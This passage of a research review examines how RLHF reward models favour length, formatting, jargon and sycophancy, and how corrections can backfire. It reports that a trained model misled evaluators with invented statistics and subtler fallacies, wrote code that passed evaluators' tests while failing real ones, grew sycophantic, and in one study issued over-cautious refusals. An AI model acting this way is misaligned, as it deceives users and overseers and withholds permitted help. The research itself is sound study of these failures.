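In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. The second task, programming, had no large set of human judgments, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward after a pilot study in which people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

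The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, such as teachers and editors, and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer, the programmers had ten minutes, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each comparison used 250 questions.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
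| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so better answers can't explain the higher approval there.

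Lower effort doesn't explain the change. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible evaluators don't account for the result. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. The flawed reward is therefore a likelier cause than reinforcement learning itself.

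The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote had no assertive tone, but they were harder to read and tended to pass the tests evaluators wrote, even when they failed most of the benchmark's own. Training on human approval can therefore increase whatever makes errors hard to find, including an assertive tone when it has that effect.

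Wen and colleagues used small models and strict time limits, and people with more time might catch more errors. They reply that the feedback used to train and rank models often comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on a comparison. Hosking and colleagues suggested that training and paying annotators for accuracy might reduce the influence of tone. Wen's evaluators had practice and bonuses, but they still approved most of the wrong answers about passages that the model gave after RLHF.

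### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a related trait. An answer that endorses the user's opinion may seem more accurate to an annotator who shares it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that the part of the study with human judges used a model explicitly prompted to deceive people. That part therefore shows that people can fall for such answers, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

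In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

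## How to tell a confound from a real preference

Length, formatting and an assertive tone all correlate with preference labels, but a developer can't tell from a correlation whether to stop rewarding the trait. Annotators might choose longer answers for any of four reasons.

| Why the longer answer wins | Example | Should the reward favour length? |
|---|---|---|
| People want the trait itself | A parent asks for a bedtime story and prefers the long one | Yes, where people want it |
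| The trait carries something people want | The longer travel guide names more museums | Only as far as the extra words name museums |
| The trait shares a cause with quality | A stronger model writes more and also makes fewer mistakes | No, if the reward model can recognise mistakes directly |
| The trait sways judgment without adding value | The longer answer looks researched, so nobody checks it | No |

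Only the last reason clearly justifies removing length from the reward. If longer responses contain more facts, subtracting points for every extra word penalises those facts as well as the padding.

A confound is harder to handle when length and quality share a cause, as when stronger models write answers that are both longer and better. Length then helps predict quality as long as the answers come from the same models as before. It stops helping once a policy learns to write more, because writing more doesn't make the policy a stronger model. But without length, a reward model may have little other signal to use. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT labels for length, their reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

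### Two groups with the same labels

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers. Only the longer answer is correct in 40 pairs, and only the shorter one is correct in 20. In the other 40, both are correct or both are wrong. One group judges only correctness and tosses a coin for those 40. Another group ignores correctness and picks the longer answer 60% of the time.

| Pairs | Number | Longer answer chosen, correctness group | Longer answer chosen, length group |
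|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer answer is correct | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Only the shorter answer is correct | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Neither has the advantage | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| All pairs | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Both groups pick the longer answer 60% of the time, and so would any mixture of the two. Someone who has only the choices and the word counts can't tell the groups apart, however many pairs they collect.

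Correctness labels separate a confound from a real preference. The 20 pairs where only the shorter answer is correct give the clearest evidence, because the first group never picks the longer answer and the second picks it 12 times. The 40 even pairs are much less informative, because the difference between 20 and 24 could easily be chance.

The correctness labels have to come from an independent check. If annotators in the second group also mark whichever answer they prefer as correct, their choices will seem to follow correctness perfectly. This is a realistic worry because of the halo effect and because crowdworkers miss errors in assertive answers.

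Even good correctness labels don't show why the second group prefers longer responses. Its members may enjoy the detail, or they may be choosing by appearance.

### Holding measured traits equal

A regression can make this kind of split for many traits at once. In the example, a Bradley–Terry regression on length alone gives the longer answer a log-odds lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in both groups. Adding correctness to the regression reduces the lead to zero in the first group but leaves it at 0.41 in the second. However, a regression can control only for traits that someone has measured, and arena style control doesn't include accuracy.

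Adding measurements can also change what an estimate means. If a researcher adjusts for the number of facts in each answer, the weight on length no longer includes the appeal of the extra facts in longer answers. That weight is useful to a developer worried about padding, but it's the wrong figure for predicting whether users would like fuller answers.

A regression also needs enough pairs in which the traits favour different answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much this matters for reward models. They took UltraFeedback answers with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and created artificial preference labels from a fixed rule:

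reward = 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction-following

They trained reward models on the text and labels but not the scores. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, and the sets differed in how strongly a lead on one quality correlated with a lead on the other. If the leads follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which one answer is better on one quality and the other answer is better on the other is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. The second column below lists this share.

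| Correlation in training | Pairs where the qualities conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy on pairs like those in training hardly changed, while accuracy on conflicting pairs fell by almost seven points. A developer who tested only on data similar to the training set would miss the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is close to an ordinary dataset. These were small reward models with artificial labels, but the same problem should arise with an answer's length and accuracy if the longer answer is nearly always the more accurate one.

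### Rewriting one trait

Researchers can make counterfactual pairs, like those in *From Lists to Emojis*, in which the two responses differ in only one trait, rather than look for such pairs in existing data. For bold text, this takes little more than deleting asterisks. Most other traits require a rewrite, and a language model asked to change one trait tends to change others too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) scrambled the spelling of some words, but only in film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to make a review begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the spelling. A reward model scored one misspelt review at −7.6 and the rewrite at −5.6, so a simple comparison suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

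Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review again so that it began with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the right answer, that the first letter makes no difference. Averaged over many answers, the estimate is

effect of a trait = average of (score of the rewrite with the trait − score of the rewrite without it)

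As the researchers added more misspellings, the estimates from the original reviews and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

The proof that the unwanted changes cancel out needs two assumptions. The changes must follow the same pattern whether GPT-4o adds or removes the trait, so it can't correct more spelling when adding the trait than when removing it. They must also affect the reward separately from the trait, so a misspelling must lower the reward by the same amount whether or not the review begins with a vowel.

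Length can easily break the first assumption. A model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and drop some when asked to shorten it. The two versions then differ in content as well as length, and a second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference. This is an error if the researcher wants to measure the effect of extra words alone, but not if they want to include the effect of the facts that usually come with them.

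Double rewrites gave much smaller estimates of length's effect on several leading reward models than comparisons between naturally long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of those comparisons. They also found that OffsetBias, the reward model retrained to remove several biases, had improved less on length than it first seemed and may have started to penalise complexity.

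These results concern what reward models respond to, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear how they carry over to a trained policy. A policy can still lengthen its answers if the content that earns reward takes more words. Adding a trait to answers that lack it may also have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. The effect of adding it is more relevant to a developer worried that short answers will get longer.

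### People and reward models on the same pairs

Finding out whether a reward model's preference is a mistake requires people to judge the same counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five traits: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

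The study used 100 questions for each trait. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy were generated to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and those for vagueness were about language-processing research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to have more of the trait, then rewrote that version to have less. People and models compared the two rewrites.

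Three people voted on each pair and could mark a tie. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged four of the traits. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because doing so required specialist knowledge, so those votes came from people who knew the hypothesis.

Four reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork, chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. But they chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

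A reward model's strong preference for lists may therefore be a real human preference, at least for questions like these. The length result fits the idea that people usually choose longer answers for their content. Annotators slightly favour the longer answer in most ordinary datasets, but the instruction here was to lengthen the answer and "change *nothing* else", and most people preferred the short version. The jargon result is harder to judge because GPT-4o was told to write for a technically proficient audience, but the voters were members of the public, and specialists might have chosen differently.

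The votes on individual pairs are also less reliable than the averages. The agreement rates in the paper imply that all three voters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear winner, compared with 56 of 98 for vagueness. Three voters choosing at random between the two responses would agree on a quarter of pairs, though this comparison is rough because voters could also choose a tie. Some of the apparent disagreement between people and reward models must therefore be noise in the human votes.

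Similar averages can also hide disagreement. Reward models and people chose the sycophantic answer about equally often, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### From training data to a correction

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. An answer was chosen 65.5% of the time when it was the only structured one in its pair, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one containing jargon. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a trait correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

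People rejected jargon in the rewritten pairs, although the chosen answers in the training data contained it slightly more often. The researchers suggest that people notice a trait more when it is the main difference between two answers. In ordinary answers, jargon may also come with expert knowledge, which a rewrite doesn't add.

Skews in the training data don't fully explain the reward models' preferences. Length had about the same correlation with choices in the training data as on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the short version, yet the reward models favoured length. The researchers also didn't train reward models on data with more or less of each skew. The experiment with a few hundred bold pairs planted in UltraFeedback is better evidence that skewed labels can create such a preference.

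Their correction is counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 new pairs for most traits, adding some ordinary examples for structure and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

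| Trait | Preference for the trait | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. But the improvement was clear only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models moved towards the human average without clearly agreeing with people on more pairs. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement may have risen, because the reward models had not favoured these traits more than people did.

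The method makes this kind of overcorrection likely. Every new pair puts the trait in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize the trait whether or not people like it. Developers would do better to compare human and model choices first and correct only the traits on which they differ. The researchers also trained one set of models on length, jargon and vagueness together. Those models' preference for length fell to 45.2% and for jargon to just over 23%, both closer to the human figures, while their RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. The researchers didn't train a policy against any of the corrected models.

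### Randomising what people see

Showing annotators two versions of the same answer side by side may draw their attention to a trait they would otherwise overlook. Randomised presentation avoids this. Suppose an arena shows visitors two different answers and randomly chooses whether the first appears with or without bold text. If the first answer wins 60% of votes with bold text and 52% without it, the bold text caused the eight-point difference, apart from sampling error. The content and the voters are the same on average in both conditions, so researchers don't have to measure every other trait, as they would for a regression.

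Randomisation can show whether bold text changes votes, but not whether the change is good. To find out, the arena could check whether bold text helps wrong answers as much as right ones, or whether readers find information faster with it. Length is also hard to test by randomisation, because somebody has to write the longer version.

A separate problem arises when the people who vote also write the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Ordinary users ask simpler questions and might reject the same jargon. The user's expertise influences both the answers they see and the ones they choose, which makes it a confounder in the strict causal sense. A reward model trained on these votes has little evidence of how ordinary users would judge the experts' answers.

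In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the annotator's goal always matches the type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. To test how much this confound matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets of 30,000 examples in which the goal matched the prompt type in 50% to 100% of cases.

They compared three reward models that used the annotator's goal. The basic one took the goal as an extra input. The two-headed one processed the text in a shared network and had a separate output for each goal. The adversarial one added a penalty when another network could predict the goal from the shared network's output, to stop the reward model from relying on the type of prompt. The table gives their accuracy on new examples.

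| Goal matches prompt in training | Basic, mismatched tests | Two-headed, mismatched tests | Adversarial, mismatched tests | Adversarial, matched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When the training data contained no mismatched examples, all three models did little better than chance on such examples, and the more elaborate designs didn't help. When 10% of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model gained about five points. Better architecture therefore helps only if the training data include some mismatched examples. Accuracy on matched examples was highest where the link between goal and prompt was strongest, so an ordinary test would again give the highest scores where the problem was most severe.

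In practice, developers rarely know each user's goal, and these labels were partly synthetic. The researchers suggest asking users for reasons or inferring goals from context. The gold standard, they say, is to randomly assign prompts and answers across a representative population, but they didn't try this with people. An annotator who judges a stranger's prompt also has to guess what the stranger wanted. An arena could instead let users write their own prompts and randomise only the style of the answers. That would measure how experts react to jargon in answers to their own questions, but not how anyone else would react to those answers.

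### Searching for traits nobody has listed

All these methods start with a trait somebody already suspects. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for traits nobody has suspected yet. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. To test whether a trained classifier depends on a pattern, the system has a language model edit the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label clearly drops, it was using the pattern.

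The main test used pairs of sentences, where a classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced 625 candidate patterns and kept ten, including negative words and heavy overlap between the sentences, both of which earlier researchers had found by hand. An older classifier called BERT depended on nine of the ten, and a stronger one, RoBERTa, depended on six. Different models can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same data.

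The pattern most strongly correlated with a label failed the test on both classifiers. The paper takes this as a sign that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a pattern that correlates with a label, but the test had only 27 examples, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. The average drop in confidence was 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed.

Film reviews served as a control. Words such as "superb" and "worst" predicted whether a review was positive or negative, but removing them while keeping the opinion barely changed the classifier's predictions. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed the test. These words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect, just as longer text can contain more facts. The classifier could still detect the opinion from the rest of the review. The control used one classifier and one training run.

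The search can find only patterns that a short program can detect, so it would probably miss vagueness or a subtle change of tone. The edits may also change other things, although a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 kept the correct label. When several patterns occurred together, the system removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate each one's contribution.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the search on preference data, using RewardBench 2. It found that the labels were linked to length and list formatting in one part of the benchmark and to Markdown headers in another. The strongest link was in the safety questions, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. The apology may be a shortcut, but refusing a dangerous request is often the right answer, and the search can't separate the two. A researcher could remove the apology, keep the refusal, and see whether reward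 models and people still prefer the response.

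## What happens when a trait is removed from the reward

A developer who doesn't want length itself to earn reward can correct the score, retrain the reward model or change the training pairs. Most of the corrections below target length, and they usually make answers shorter. The harder questions are whether they also remove useful content and whether training then favours another surface trait.

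### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

corrected reward = R − λ × tokens / 100

Suppose the reward model's score, R, is one point higher for the long, wrong leap-year answer (350 tokens) than for the short, correct one (50 tokens). The length penalty subtracts λ points per 100 tokens. With λ = 1, the long answer loses 3.5 points and the short one loses 0.5, so the short one now leads by 2. Because the penalty depends only on length, the ranking would have changed in the same way if the long answer had been the correct one.

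A single value of λ is also appropriate only if every extra token raises the score by the same amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* tested this by training a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A penalty large enough to cancel the slope for short answers therefore lowers the scores of long ones too much.

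Post-hoc calibration follows the curve more closely. Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *RSI Arena*, estimate the average score at each length from answers of similar length, then subtract it:

corrected score = score − average score of answers of about that length

Correcting reward scores for length needs no retraining. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the original paper reported an average gain of 2.93 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. Using the corrected scores for DPO raised win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B models. But the method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so if longer answers really are better on average, it subtracts that advantage too.

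### Retraining the reward model

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, that share the same network. Together the heads learn to fit the annotators' choices, but one is also trained to correlate with length and the other, the quality head, is trained not to. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head. The paper reports that this brought the quality head's correlation with length close to zero with little loss of accuracy, and that the resulting policies outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length.

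FiMi-RM, the method that *Bias Fitting* proposes, uses the fitted curve during training. The small network learns to predict the reward from length, and the reward model learns to make that prediction fail:

loss for the reward model = Bradley–Terry loss + |correlation(reward, predicted reward)|

The two alternate every eight steps. The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and tested them on about 5,000 more. The chosen answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward model picked the chosen answer in 80.7% of pairs where it was longer but only 56.9% where it was shorter. With FiMi-RM, these figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. With Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM raised accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer was shorter from 47.6%, which is worse than chance, to 66.4%.

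The researchers then had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and used DPO to train a policy on each relabeled set. The table gives average length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate against the model before DPO, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Reward model | Qwen, length | Qwen, win rate | Gemma, length | Gemma, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 58.6% | 267 | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 250 | 57.8% |
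| ODIN | 244 | 58.9% | 214 | 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 174 | 62.2% | 189 | 59.5% |

FiMi-RM did best in both settings, but its creators ran the comparison and gave no measure of uncertainty. Most of the other differences are too small to rank the methods. A different λ would also have changed the penalty's results.

Causal regularization is meant to work for any trait. Wang and others (2025) trained a causal reward model with a penalty for treating groups of answers differently when they should be equivalent, such as reviews that mention an irrelevant concept and reviews that don't. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A model that ignores a trait should have a low penalty, but a low penalty doesn't prove that the model ignores the trait. In Lamparth and colleagues' summary, one version relied less on irrelevant concepts and handled sentiment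 in restaurant and film reviews better. Another version lost up to 21 points of accuracy on film reviews, though that may have been a failed training run.

### Adding ties and reasons

Developers can also keep the training method and add pairs that contain the missing information, such as ties. A tie here is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a surface trait, with each answer marked as the winner half the time. Ties train reward models to give the trait no weight, whereas the counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added trained them to score it lower.

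Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why ordinary data can't do this. A trait earns credit either because winners have more of it on average, or because it rises and falls with a quality that people do want. Both are properties of the data's source, so collecting more pairs from the same source leaves them in place. In DPO, the loss on a tie is

tie loss = −½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

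where m is the margin, the difference between the scores that the policy implicitly gives the two answers, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero. At a margin of 2 in either direction it is 1.13, so training pulls the two scores together.

Training on thousands of ties takes a lot of compute, and a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. Moya and colleagues therefore rank ties by the size of the margin and train on those with the largest. They prove that this is the best choice on average when only the margins are known, if the policy is log-linear and the differences between tied answers follow a particular normal distribution. Some ties can still increase reliance on the unwanted traits, because a tie that corrects the weight on one trait may move the weight on another in the wrong direction.

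They tested the idea on Llama 3.2 1B with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, while seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in training but negatively in the test. Test accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the other task, the safe answer was always right, but it usually had more emojis than the other answer in training and fewer in the test. The same comparison gave accuracies of 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage over random selection shrank as the number of selected ties approached the full pool, so choosing ties by margin saves computation but doesn't beat using all of them.

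The researchers knew which details were irrelevant because they had designed the tasks. With ordinary answers, someone would have to change the length or tone without changing how useful the answer is, which is difficult, as the previous section explains. They would also have to be right that nobody cares about the trait. Scoring a long and a short bedtime story as a tie would be a mistake if the parent wanted the long one.

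Annotators' reasons could help with that decision. ReCouPLe (2026), a method from robotics, trains a reward model on people's stated reasons as well as their choices. In the leap-year example, the second annotator could say she picked the wrong answer for its history, and training could then credit the history and not the bold heading. The third annotator's reason would reinforce the error, since he believed the answer was correct. Reasons therefore help most with traits that people know they are responding to.

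### Prompts that call for long answers

Bu and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that a correction can cause errors when it treats all length as padding. They applied two existing methods, ODIN and length balancing, to WebGPT, a dataset on which Singhal and colleagues had already tried length balancing. Both methods reduced the correlation between length and reward, but according to Lamparth and colleagues, both also more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer.

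The damage carried over to the trained policy. The table compares each corrected policy with the uncorrected one, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Correction | Average length | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 228 | 37% | 28% |

Length balancing made answers much shorter than those of the starting model, which averaged 198 tokens. This looks like overcorrection, since the answers left out detail that the questions required. But Bu and colleagues didn't measure other traits, so part of the loss could have another cause.

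The paper's method keeps ODIN's length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. An answer can then still earn reward for length when the prompt asks for a full explanation, but not when it asks a simple question. The method won more comparisons than it lost and shortened answers only modestly. This result comes from a single run, and the method depends on the reward model correctly predicting from the prompt how much detail the user wants, which annotators often disagree about.

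### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

A correction can also hurt by shifting the policy towards a different trait. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and tested for it with the length penalty given above. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They sampled four answers per prompt and trained for 600 steps with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds for each value.

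The factual accuracy test used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark that requires written answers. The model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The sycophancy test measured how often the model changed its answers when they were questioned.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
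| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| All answers changed when questioned | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

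The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended. But at λ = 8 the model was right much less often on TriviaQA and stated slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell). These changes were all statistically significant, while MMLU accuracy and both measures of sycophancy did not change significantly. At λ = 4 the measures of confidence and accuracy moved in the same direction as at λ = 8, but mostly within the margin of error.

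The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on confidence and accuracy, so ordinary RLHF didn't cause the effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error in a single run is only about three percentage points either way, so most of that width must come from differences between the four seeds.

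Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a length penalty removes hedging first. Models often hedge when they are unsure, which takes words, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. A policy that must write less can therefore use fewer tokens and gain reward by sounding sure. This explanation fits what other studies found about hedging, but the researchers didn't test whether confidence earned more reward in their runs.

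The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, with 15 points coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty reduced factual accuracy than that it shifted the policy towards confidence. The researchers didn't check whether the penalised models refused more TriviaQA questions, though they think this is unlikely.

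Other work suggests that the side effect can vary by setting. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, used the same kind of penalty on three larger models with a different reward model. GPT-4's ratings of the policy still declined late in training, and the remaining problem seemed to be over-cautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare their frequency with that of an unpenalised policy.

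Penalising length could also affect sycophancy, because the two are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts. Each poster had asked whether they were in the wrong, and other users had judged that they were. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although sycophancy didn't clearly increase in the training experiment.

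### Why a fixed dataset can't show what happened

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, confirming that the score no longer correlates with length and that the reward model still picks the better answer about as often as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another trait. This is because training makes the policy write different answers from those in the dataset, and traits that are unrelated in the dataset may be linked in the policy's answers.

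A simplified version of their proof uses two surface traits, length and confidence, along with accuracy, the quality that the developer wants. Suppose the reward is

length + confidence + accuracy

with each measured in standard deviations. In the test dataset the three are unrelated. The correction removes length, leaving confidence + accuracy, and the test confirms that length no longer affects the score.

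The developer then trains a policy. If the traits are normally distributed in the starting model's answers and β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model, is 1, training raises each trait by the sum of its correlations with the traits in the reward. A trait that is itself in the reward adds 1 to its own sum. The table shows three starting models. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in all three, and only the correlations with length differ.

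| Starting model's longer answers | Rise in confidence, before and after correction | Rise in accuracy, before and after correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate (−0.5) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | Success |
| Less confident (−0.5), slightly more accurate (+0.25) | 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 and 1 | Substitution |
| More accurate (+0.5) | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | Overcorrection |

In the second row, rewarding length had been lowering confidence, because this model hedges when it writes more. When length is removed from the reward, confidence rises and accuracy falls slightly. The reward model, the correction and the dataset are the same in every row, so a score computed from them can't distinguish the rows. Adding more answers of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true accuracy of each one. In a fourth possible outcome, which the researchers call contaminated success, accuracy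 improves but another surface trait also changes.

Another limitation is that benchmarks such as RewardBench usually measure only how often the better answer gets the higher score, not the size of the gap. If a correction halves every gap, accuracy stays the same, but training on the corrected reward has the same effect as doubling β, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

The theorem shows that these failures are possible, but not how common they are. Tests on fixed datasets are still somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment with ten reward models of varying accuracy by Wen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied misleading answers. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the reward models' performance in best-of-n selection and 0.61 with their performance in PPO. The theorem also has an exception when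 the test answers come from the starting model itself and β is known. A developer can then weight those answers by how probable training would make them, but this becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

### Testing the trained policy

The test that works is to train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare their answers on true quality and every other surface trait of concern. If quality improves and the other traits don't change, the correction succeeded. If quality falls, the problem is overcorrection when the other traits are unchanged and harmful substitution when any of them changed.

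Lamparth and colleagues prove that this test is sufficient. The proof is short because the test measures exactly the quantities that define the outcomes. In practice, true quality is hard to measure, and preference labels are used because no reliable measure of it is available. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families, reporting length, confidence and sycophancy each time, and trying weaker versions of any correction that lowers quality. If a weaker version improves quality, the original correction was too strong, and if none does, the trait probably carried useful information.

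They applied part of this test to two published corrections. One was the post-hoc calibration described above. The other, from *One Bias After Another*, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and removes it. That paper shares three authors with the re-evaluation. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each chose the best one with and without each correction. The table shows length-controlled win rates for the corrected choice against the uncorrected one on AlpacaEval prompts, so 50% means no difference.

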